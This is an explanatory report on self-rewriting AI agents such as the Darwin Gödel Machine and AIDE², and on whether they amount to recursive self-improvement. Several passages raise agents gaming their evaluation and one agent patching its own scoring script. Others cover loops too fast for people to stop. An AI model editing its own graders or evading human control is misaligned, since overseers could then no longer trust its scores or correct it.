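# Are self-rewriting AI agents early evidence of recursive self-improvement?

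## What self-rewriting agents are and why they entered the intelligence-explosion debate

A self-rewriting agent is an AI agent that edits its own code, prompts or tools. Researchers have built such agents since 2023. The agent changes its program, a test measures how well the new version works, and the versions worth keeping become the starting point for further changes. This looks much like recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system's gains make it better at producing its next gains. RSI would drive the supposed intelligence explosion, a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability. Researchers disagree about how closely self-rewriting agents resemble RSI.

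### Models, scaffolds and tests

Every self-rewriting agent contains a base model, a trained language model such as GPT-4 or Claude. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces from the text it is given. In the main experiments with these agents, the weights are frozen, meaning they stay the same throughout.

A base model can write a program on its own, but it needs a scaffold to open a file or run a test. The scaffold, which some papers call the harness, is the code around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory, search and checks. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), one of the best-known experiments with self-rewriting agents, starts with an agent whose scaffold has just two tools. One runs shell commands. The other views and edits only whole files, so the model must write out an entire file again to change one line. A programmer could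 fix this in an afternoon without changing the model, and a self-rewriting agent makes this kind of repair to itself.

Experimenters use a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically graded tasks, to tell whether a rewrite improved or damaged an agent. SWE-bench, the usual benchmark for coding agents, supplies a software repository and a description of a real problem in it, then runs tests that the agent has not seen. But when experimenters use a benchmark to choose between agents, the winners' scores soon overstate their ability. If 80 equally good agents each attempt 60 tasks, with a 30% chance of success on each task, the luckiest will typically score about 45%, which will look like a large improvement. Experimenters therefore keep back a held-out test, a set of tasks never used to choose between agents, to measure whether a gain is general.

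### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Its successors would be better designers still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

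The weak point in Good's argument is the step from better machines to an "explosion", because each machine may well be able to design a better one while the improvements get smaller. If each gain were half the previous one, the total would never exceed twice the first gain, however long the process ran, whereas gains that grew even slightly each time would add up without limit. Good's paragraph does not establish which would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later treated the paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

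Good's machine also starts out far above human level, whereas the self-rewriting agents did not. They do share the second step of his argument. An agent is largely a program, so an agent that can write programs already has some of the skill needed to make agents. The people who build these agents trace their work to Good on this basis, and *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both cite him.

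### The Gödel machine: rewrite only after proof

Good offered no mechanism. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked one out on paper. The machine begins with some ordinary, probably mediocre program for the task at hand. Next to it runs a proof searcher. The software also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u. Typically u is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

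u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof. It is looking for a theorem of one particular form:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program, which goes on searching)

Once it has a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of it, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality, where the machine goes on searching, includes every better rewrite that the searcher might still find, so a proof that switching now is better also proves that it is better than waiting for one of those. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The left-hand side likewise includes the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites. A Gödel machine could therefore make itself worse at today's task in order to become better at improving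 itself, if it could prove that doing so would lead to higher utility overall.

Such proofs are easy only in toy cases. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but is stuck in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A few axioms are enough to prove that it should stop the set-up and press the lever. But Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine must skip some rewrites that would help. A machine with limited time and memory must also skip rewrites whose proofs it cannot finish. The first limit did not worry Schmidhuber much, because he thought that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists.

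But humans can try a change and see whether it helps. When the agent contains a language model, this seems to be the only option, because a proof would need axioms for how billions of weights respond to a new prompt or tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds like an obvious help to a coding agent but may confuse the agent in some set-ups even if it works well in others.

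### From proof to testing

STOP had already put testing in the place of proof in 2023. Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short program, the improver, which sends GPT-4 a piece of code along with a description of how to score it, collects several revisions and returns the one with the best score. Then they fed the improver its own source code. An improver's score, û, is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of other tasks, and each round follows the rule

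Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The current improver uses the language model L to improve itself. Because L never changes, Zelikman and colleagues declined to call the result full RSI.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) applied the idea to a complete software-writing agent. In earlier work on automated agent design, a fixed agent modified other agents. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) instead had the best agent so far edit its own codebase to make the next one. They chose the best agent with a formula that gave half the weight to benchmark score and a quarter each to cost and speed. They hoped that gains in coding skill would compound.

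Testing is practical, but it proves much less than Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers the machine's whole future. A benchmark score measures only how one agent did on some tasks, so concluding that a higher-scoring agent will produce better agents requires a further premise. Zhang and colleagues openly state as a key assumption that a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates better coding, and that better coding means better self-modification, because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the work, is less careful in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, and presents the link as something the results show. Much of the disagreement about these systems comes from this premise.

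### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM keeps an archive of earlier agents, from which it derives new ones. The archive starts with a single agent, the one with two tools. A run lasts 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

An iteration begins with the choice of a parent. Chance decides, but with weights. If α is the share of benchmark tasks that an agent solved and n the number of its children that can still edit code, its weight is

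w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few working children. A childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 30% has a weight of about 0.12. Once the stronger agent has three working children, its weight drops to 0.125, and the two are about equally likely to be picked. No agent's weight ever reaches zero, but an agent with a perfect score is excluded from the draw because it has nothing left to fix.

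The next step is to diagnose the parent's failures. The paper's main text describes the parent as doing this itself, but in the implementation a separate model, OpenAI's o1, does it. The model receives the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the parent's patch, and the benchmark's private tests, which the parent never sees. It is instructed to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, rather than a fix specific to the failed task, and to write it as a GitHub-style feature request. In *Hyperagents*, a successor to the DGM, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify this hand-made step as a bottleneck because no agent in the archive can alter it.

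The parent now gets the feature request as an ordinary programming job, except that the repository it has to change is its own. For example, the request might be for an edit tool that replaces a few lines instead of a whole file. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the new tool into a copy of its code, and that copy is the child.

Testing happens in stages to save money, because a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000. The child first attempts ten tasks, which mainly test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

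The last step is to keep or discard the child. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't outperform its parent or any other agent. This lenient rule comes from research on open-endedness, the continual production of new and useful things without a fixed final objective. A mediocre agent may carry a feature that helps only several generations later, and a rule that kept only the best agents would discard it.

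The agents can rewrite their own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the base model, the diagnosis step, the benchmark, the formula for choosing parents or the rule for admission to the archive. The last two belong to the outer loop, the procedure that chooses which agent to modify, grades the result and decides what to keep. Zhang and colleagues leave an editable outer loop, and agents that retrain their own base model, to future work.

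### The main systems in order

- 2023: STOP. A short improver program revises its own source code with the help of GPT-4.
- April 2025: SICA. The best coding agent so far edits its own codebase.
- May 2025: DGM. Almost any agent in a growing archive can become the parent of the next one.
- 2026: Huxley-Gödel Machine. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, pick parents by the combined test record of an agent and all its descendants; Wang and colleagues had posted a first version in October 2025.
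- March 2026: Hyperagents. Zhang and colleagues put the agent that solves tasks and the agent that writes the modifications into one program, so that both are open to rewriting.
- September 2026: AIDE². Srikanth and colleagues, at the company Weco AI, have a human-built research agent rewrite a simpler agent of similar design, and each accepted rewrite becomes the version that the next round edits.

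The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers Gödel Agent, which modifies itself while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds its own tools during a task. Successors continue to appear, including *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026).

### Two readings

On the feedback-loop reading, self-rewriting agents are an early, working form of recursive self-improvement because the agent produced in one round carries out the next, and does so better than its predecessor. The loop is weak because its base models are weak, and it will strengthen as they improve.

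On the bounded-search reading, the same systems search for a good scaffold within limits set by a fixed model, benchmark and outer loop. This search can find real improvements, but they run out once the scaffold brings out most of what the model can do.

The dispute is partly over how to define recursive self-improvement, including what a system must do to qualify and whether the "self" is the scaffold, the model or the whole laboratory that trains the model. Experiments can address the remaining questions. Does an agent that gets better at coding also get better at improving agents? Do the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next? Does a stronger base model strengthen the self-improvement loop, or does it leave the scaffold with less to add? Can the loop keep producing improvements after it has exhausted the benchmark its designers gave it?

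## The case that these agents are a first working feedback loop

The case for a feedback loop depends on the premise that an agent that codes better will also rewrite itself better. If so, each child starts from better code and is a better programmer than its parent, so the next child should be better still.

Zhang and colleagues chose coding benchmarks for the DGM so that one score would measure both how well an agent solves other people's problems and how well it can rewrite itself. They criticize earlier systems, including STOP, for testing agents on tasks that do not always require the skills used in self-improvement. An agent that became better at grade-school arithmetic, for example, would be little better at improving its own code.

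Rising scores alone are not enough to support the argument, because any search that builds on its earlier winners will accumulate gains. Plant breeders have improved wheat this way for millennia, but nobody expects runaway improvement, because the wheat does not do the breeding. On the feedback-loop reading, self-rewriting agents are different because the winning agents also write the next rewrites. The most important evidence is therefore whether scores rise further when improved agents write the rewrites than when unimproved agents do.

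### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations with a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened to remove unsolvable tasks. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks it attempted, and its best descendant solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of smaller programming exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Python, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

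The Polyglot figures come from the full benchmark. On the 50 tasks used to compare agents during the run, the best agent scored 38.0%, about seven points higher than on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the gap probably arose because picking winners on a small number of tasks overstates their scores. Even on the full benchmark, the best agent scored more than twice as high as the starting agent.

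The improvements were modest engineering changes. One made the agent retry, up to three attempts in total, if its patch was empty or changed only test files. Another let it view a range of lines instead of a whole file. Agent 24 gained an edit tool that replaces one exact string, and many later agents descend from that agent. Other rewrites had the agent produce several solutions and ask a model to pick the best.

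After two weeks of this, the DGM's best agent was level with agents designed by people. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results SWE-bench's maintainers had reproduced by April 2025, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude. On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent scored well above Aider, a popular coding agent that people had developed against that benchmark for over a year. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple agent, so a good part of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench was catching up with what people already knew how to build. They leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

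Some of the gains carried over to tests not used in the run. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved there. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Changing the base model gave similarly mixed results. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks there, while the starting scaffold solved only 19.0%. On Polyglot, where the run had tested agents with OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved scaffold scored only about a point higher than the starting one when either version of Claude was used instead.

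These scores, from experiments in spring 2025, are all out of date. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached 93.9% on SWE-bench, according to *Recursive self-improvement, explained*, in the newsletter deeptechstars. The DGM remains interesting for its ablations, which compare the full system with versions that lack one of its parts.

### How much of the gain was feedback

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
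|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver: the starting agent writes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version with the fixed improver tests whether improved agents are better at making further improvements. It still keeps an archive and picks promising parents from it, but the original two-tool agent does all the rewriting, however good the agent it is rewriting. This version's scores rose early, then the gains tapered off. Sakana AI takes the gap between this version and the full DGM as experimental confirmation that the DGM's ability to modify its own code speeds up its learning.

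The gap supports the feedback-loop reading and gives a rough estimate of the feedback's size. On SWE-bench, the DGM gained 30 points and the version with a fixed improver gained 19, which leaves 11 for feedback to explain. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the gains were 24 and 14 points. A fixed improver was therefore enough to produce most of the gain on both benchmarks.

The 11 points also come from a single run of each version. Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between that average and the fixed improver's 28.0%, although they report no repeats of the fixed-improver version. The comparison also holds the number of iterations equal but not the spending. On SWE-bench, a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000, less than half as much as a full DGM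 run. Some of the extra money went on testing, because the full DGM produced more agents that were fit to test.

That surplus of working agents is itself evidence of a feedback loop. Of the children that the full DGM produced, 51.3% could still edit a codebase, compared with 32.5% with the fixed improver, or 41 children against 26 in a run of 80. This is the paper's closest measure of skill at rewriting agents, but it sets a low standard, because a child can meet it without being any better than its parent. The share was also only 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its agents did rewrite themselves.

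The version without an archive also complicates the feedback-loop reading. Its agents still rewrite themselves, and each working child replaces its parent. Yet it ended at 23.0% on SWE-bench and no higher than it began on Polyglot, because a poor rewrite handicapped later agents. Such a loop can compound damage as well as gains. Always choosing the best agent as the parent worked better, but only about as well as the fixed improver. In these runs, self-rewriting helped only when combined with a well-designed outer loop, which people had written and no agent could change.

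### AIDE²: grading agents on research

Improving an AI agent involves deciding what to try, running experiments and judging the results, as well as fixing bugs. Srikanth and colleagues therefore graded agents on AI research and development. Their motive is partly economic, since research tends to yield less per dollar as spending accumulates, and a research process that kept raising its own efficiency might offset that decline.

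AIDE² consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a piece of code and a score to raise, for instance a script that trains a model and a measure of the model's accuracy. The agent edits the code, sees a public score and edits again, until it has spent a fixed number of dollars on language-model fees and computing. It then submits one solution of its choice. The outer loop scores this solution on private data that the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is the average of its private scores:

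g(a) = (1/T) × [ r₁(x₁) + … + r_T(x_T) ]

Here a is the agent, T is the number of tasks, xₜ is the solution submitted for task t, and rₜ is the private score on that task. Another research agent then reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the best one so far. If the new version gets a higher grade, it replaces that agent as the best so far.

This design prevents an agent from winning by spending more or by overfitting to the public score. Every agent has the same budget for a given task, and the winner is decided by a private grade. About a quarter of the rewrites that were graded but lost had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. The tasks covered training machine-learning models, devising heuristics for combinatorial puzzles, and improving the prompts and code of AI agents. Improving agents is close to what AIDE² itself does, so the graded skill is closer to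 the skill needed for self-improvement than it is in the DGM.

The main run lasted eight days. It began with a pared-down version of AIDE, an earlier research agent from Weco AI, and produced 99 proposed rewrites. Seven were accepted, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues also graded Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, and it got 0.749. Two further runs also made progress, with two and four accepted rewrites.

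The winning changes address problems familiar to anyone who builds such agents. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring attempt and pasted its entire history into the prompts it used for new ideas. The final agent spreads its attempts over five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and every fifth step it continues its best solution under a different strategy. It also works from a short summary of its history, which by the end of a run cut the typical prompt to about a fiftieth of its former length on two of the test benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget covers more attempts.

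### How it compared with two years of human work

Selection inflates even a private grade, so Srikanth and colleagues also ran the agents on four held-out benchmarks. In the table, higher scores are better and ± marks one standard error.

| Held-out benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming-contest optimisation, contest performance | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
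| MLE-Bench: machine-learning competitions, percentile | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench: research codebases, % improvement | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the gains are general. Its results against the human-built agent were less consistent. It tied on FML-Bench, and its lead on MLE-Bench was about the size of the statistical error. Its lead on ALE-Bench was large and clear, but the human-built agent did no better than the pared-down starting agent on that benchmark, so two years of tuning had apparently not helped with such problems.

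Weather forecasting is the most interesting case because none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model. The final agent arrived at the same family of numerical changes in all three of its attempts, with nearly identical gains. The human-built agent got that far in at most one of its three. One task with three attempts per agent is weak evidence, but the result is hard to explain as overfitting.

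Weco has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a platform of research agents that optimise code, and it raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025, according to the programme notes for *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, a talk by its chief executive, Jiang (2026). The company also supplied the human-built agent and ran the comparison. But it had no obvious reason to make its own product look weak, and Srikanth and colleagues offer one outside check. On FML-Bench, the human-built agent scored above six agents that the benchmark's creators had evaluated, by margins that were small relative to the noise. Srikanth and colleagues left out the creators' own agent, and they give no such check for the other three benchmarks.

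The bigger problem for the feedback-loop reading is that the human-built agent, powered by Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting in AIDE²'s main run, while the agents under test ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In this respect the run resembles the DGM's fixed-improver version more than the full DGM. A smaller experiment, the ignition test, did put a discovered agent in charge, but the results were inconclusive. The main run is good evidence that an automated process can now produce a research agent at least as good as one that skilled engineers had built by hand. The feedback-loop reading also requires the new agent to do the next round of work better than the old one.

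### What Clune, Schmidhuber and the DGM's builders expect

Zhang and colleagues call the DGM a step towards systems that build on their own innovations, but concede that the base model limits what it can do. They base their hope for acceleration on an analogy with science and technology, where new tools lead to discoveries that lead to more new tools. They expect better models and cheaper computing to strengthen the loop. Sakana AI adds an argument from the history of the field, in which systems that learn have tended to overtake systems designed by hand.

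Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and one of the DGM paper's senior authors, told *Der Spiegel* in July 2026 that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). These figures imply a chance of roughly 5% a year for the first two years and 18% a year for the next three. Clune evidently doesn't count the DGM as self-improving AI in this sense, even though its paper describes it as a self-improving system. He also doesn't seem to think that current agents need only a little more scale, since most of his probability falls after the first two years.

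Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects self-improving AI sooner than Clune does. He puts the odds at 30% by the end of 2027 and over 60% by the end of 2028, according to deeptechstars. The two forecasts are hard to compare because Clark and Clune may not mean the same event, and there is no agreed test for self-improving AI.

Clune supports his forecast by comparing self-improving AI to image generation. AI-generated images were poor before 2016 and startlingly realistic a few years later. He told Schlak that self-improving AI is now where image generation was a decade ago, and that solutions to every obstacle already exist and need only refinement. The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing a technology because its first versions are crude. But people, not the image generators themselves, made those improvements, using new methods, more data and more computing power. The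 precedent therefore supports rapid progress on self-rewriting agents, but not the idea that the agents will drive it. It is also only one example, and many other technologies that started out crude stayed that way.

Clune has a large stake in the outcome as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, which Schlak reports raised more than $650 million within a few months. Four of its employees wrote the DGM paper with him, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page from GV, one of the company's investors. In July 2026 the company signed a $410 million computing deal with Amazon. Amazon announced that Recursive's automated research system had beaten a record that people had set over two years on a public leaderboard. Yet the company does not present such results as recursive self-improvement. In a May 2026 interview, *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, one of its leaders said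 that no one had achieved it yet, and that asking an AI to improve something else is "just improvement".

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune argues that humanity will build self-improving AI regardless, that its benefits will probably outweigh its harms, and that people who care about safety should therefore help build it. He assumes this inevitability without arguing for it at length, and his case doesn't rest mainly on evidence from current agents, so the essay offers little to persuade someone who doubts that the loop can work at all.

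Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the Gödel machine and co-authored *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, told Schlak that the only limits to self-improvement are "the speed of light and the available computing power". But he expects the real leap to come only when AI "leaves the world behind the screens". Once robots can operate the tools and machines that only people can operate now, he argues, they can build more robots, which would form a "civilization of machines" that copies and improves itself. He considers self-improving hardware the ultimate form of scaling. If he is right, agents that rewrite their own scaffolds lack the most important part of the loop, and their success is little evidence of when that part will arrive.

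### From a working loop to an intelligence explosion

Even if the feedback-loop reading of the DGM is right, and the 11 points on SWE-bench came from real feedback, several other things would have to be true before this could lead to an intelligence explosion.

Later rewrites would have to keep producing gains, and Good's argument did not settle whether they would. For instance, an agent can gain only once from adding a new edit tool.

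The loop would also have to change the base model, and each iteration would then cost far more than the few hundred dollars it takes to test a scaffold. Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up model development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would earlier have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. The estimate also concerns a company where many researchers use AI tools, which is a very different loop from an agent rewriting its own code alone.

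Someone or something would have to keep judging the results. Improvement slows or stalls once agents have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, according to *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge announcement of a method meant to avoid this limit. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that verification is "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. If an AI can't tell whether its latest change is good, the loop may stop after one round. Yang also pointed out that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. Both points apply to the DGM and AIDE², whose designers chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for keeping a change.

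Speed also matters. The DGM and AIDE² runs each took between one and two weeks, and experiments that involve training large models would be slower still, unless the agents found ways to learn from smaller models. In AIDE², testing a rewrite cost much more than writing it, so a more capable improver would save money mainly by needing fewer attempts. The DGM's better agents also tended to cost more to run than the one it started with.

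Finally, a rapid rise in capability is a danger only if people lose control of it. Good's proviso that the machine be docile still applies, because higher scores on coding or research tasks do not make an agent more docile. For now, people can switch off a run. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on later loops being too fast for anyone to intervene, or too valuable for their owners to want to stop them.

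## The case that they are a search bounded by its benchmark

On the bounded-search reading, the gains are real and useful, but a fixed model and a fixed test can yield only a better program for that model and that test, which is no reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

Some notation makes the argument precise. Let S(p) be the score that a scaffold p earns on a benchmark B when it runs on a base model M. As long as M and B stay the same, there is some highest score S* that any scaffold can reach, so

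S(p) ≤ S* for every scaffold p

A better improver may approach the ceiling S* faster and find scaffolds that a worse one would miss, but it cannot raise S*. The full DGM's 11-point lead over the version with a fixed improver could therefore come from real feedback and still fit this reading. Feedback would bring the agents to S* sooner, and their scores would then stop rising.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the DGM's agents could, in principle, replace the base model M. The agents consist of Python code, and Python can express any program that a computer can run, including one that trains a new base model. The researchers did not test this because training a model would have needed far more computing power and made the system much more complex.

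Some of the gains do carry over to other models and tests, though. The scaffold that evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised o3-mini's score on SWE-bench from 23.0% to 33.0%, about a third of the gain it gave Claude. When Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM on Python exercises alone, its best agent did about as well in other programming languages as an agent that had evolved on all of them. STOP's results also carried over, but unevenly. Zelikman and colleagues tuned an improver on one task, finding a hidden rule in noisy data, and tried it on five others. On a standard logic puzzle it scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original improver. On a problem about where to place facilities, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. These searches evidently find scaffolds that suit a range of similar models and tasks, so they are still limited, but less narrowly than the bare argument suggests.

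### What the agents can edit and what people fixed

How tight the limits are depends on how much of the system the agents can change. The table covers the main experiment in each paper.

| Part of the system | DGM | Hyperagents | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Agent's tools, prompts and memory | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes rewrites | Partly editable: the agent writes the code, but a fixed step decides what to request | Editable | Fixed: a human-built agent |
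| Tasks | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Grading | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, though one rewrite patched a scoring script |
| Choice of parent | Fixed formula | Fixed formula | Fixed: always the best agent so far |
| Budget | Fixed iterations and time limits; spending within them can vary | Fixed iterations and time limits; spending within them can vary | Fixed dollars per task |

Hyperagents leave the most open to change. The part of the first hyperagent that writes modifications starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, and later versions can rewrite that instruction too. Zhang and colleagues argue in the hyperagents paper that every real system has some fixed parts, if only its hardware and its objective, and that theirs leaves much less fixed. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that everything be editable, since human researchers can't edit everything about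 themselves either. But the fixed parts include the tasks and the grading, which determine what counts as an improvement.

Researchers also had practical reasons for fixing these parts. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep the runs safe and comparable, and to stop agents from gaming the evaluation. The table therefore shows what the agents were allowed to do, which may be less than they were capable of.

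One side experiment with hyperagents tested this by letting the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rule started as a random draw. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced it with a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound, or UCB:

priority = score + c × √( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) )

Here N is the number of children that all agents have produced, n is the number that this agent has produced, and c sets how much exploration matters. If there are 20 children in total and c is 1, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 1.74, while one with nine gets 0.55. The rule favours agents that score well or have produced few children.

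The best agents from these runs averaged 0.49 on test tasks in paper review and robotics. Runs that kept the random draw averaged 0.43, and runs with the formula people had written averaged 0.53. These differences were within the noise. The agents could write a sensible search rule, but there is no sign that they could write a better one than their designers had.

In the Hacker News discussion *A deep dive into self-improving AI and the Darwin-Gödel Machine*, a commenter called xianshou defended the DGM by arguing that the archive "is doing real work here". Xianshou pointed to iterations 4 and 56, where a new agent scored below its parent but was an ancestor of the best agent of the run. The ablations support xianshou, but the archive was the designers' contribution and no agent could edit it, so the argument supports the DGM as a search method more than as a self-improver.

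In AIDE², the boundary around the grading was imperfect. The scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But repairing a scorer can raise an agent's grade without improving its research, so some of the rise in grades during the run may have come from the patch. The gains on the held-out benchmarks did not depend on that script.

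AIDE² controls spending better than the other two systems do. Hyperagents can make more model calls as they evolve, up to a time limit, so a higher score may partly reflect higher spending. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a comparison at equal cost to future work.

### The builders' own disclaimers

The people who build these systems concede much of this. Zelikman and colleagues called STOP "not full recursive self-improvement" in 2023. The November 2026 version of the hyperagents paper lists the fixed tasks, frozen models and fixed evaluation, and says that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

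Zhang and colleagues also report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They suggest that the fixed tasks and grading may be responsible. The frozen model could equally be the cause, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

One of the largest reported gains was on paper review, where an agent must predict whether a conference accepted a paper. The median score rose from 0 to 0.71. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning the right format, which a programmer could have supplied in minutes. An existing reviewing agent built by people scored 0.63, which is a more informative comparison than zero.

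These disclaimers cover only what the experiments have shown, not whether the loop will stay bounded. The abstract of the hyperagents paper still raises the possibility of self-accelerating progress on any task a computer can perform. The builders and their critics therefore agree more about the present systems than about what those systems will lead to.

### Who sets the goal and who judges the result

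Zitong Yang told Schlak that people still choose what to improve and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Both objections support the view that self-rewriting agents are a search bounded by its benchmark.

Yang says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would work out for itself what smaller tasks that required.

People choose the goals of self-rewriting agents, though in the DGM a model picks each improvement, and a hyperagent can change any part of its code. Yang's objection that people choose what to improve therefore holds for the goals but not for the individual changes. The paper-review test, for instance, rewards agreement with past decisions, so an agent would lose a point for accepting an excellent paper that the reviewers had wrongly rejected. The agent has no way to change its goal from predicting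 reviewers' decisions to reviewing papers well.

Yang's example of AI's poor judgement comes from Anthropic, which said that AI wrote more than 80% of its code. He argued that developers still had to check that code line by line because the AI too often made up something that did not work. Self-rewriting agents largely avoid this problem because a benchmark determines which rewrites succeed. The loop can therefore run only where somebody has already built a trustworthy test. Software has many such tests, but there is no comparable test for whether a research question is worth asking.

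### Gains follow the strength of the verifier

If Yang is right, self-improvement should work best where checking is most reliable. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found this pattern in a survey of 1,250 papers. They rank the ways of checking an AI's work from strongest to weakest:

- Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, never accept a false result.
- Execution feedback comes from running the work, for example against software tests. It is reliable but incomplete, since a faulty program can pass.
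- Learned judges are models that grade other models' work, and they can be wrong or gamed.
- Intrinsic signals, such as a model's confidence in its own answer, are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

The strongest results in the survey come from the top two levels. They include FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, and Google's AlphaEvolve, which found faster code for multiplying matrices and better ways to schedule work in data centres. A program scores every candidate in both systems. The DGM, which runs software tests, belongs on the second level.

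Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. Without any outside check, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models ended up mostly rewording what they had already written. When they received a single outside check in the third round, the amount of new information rose again. The experiment measured how much the answers changed, not how much they improved, but it does compare the same process with and without a check.

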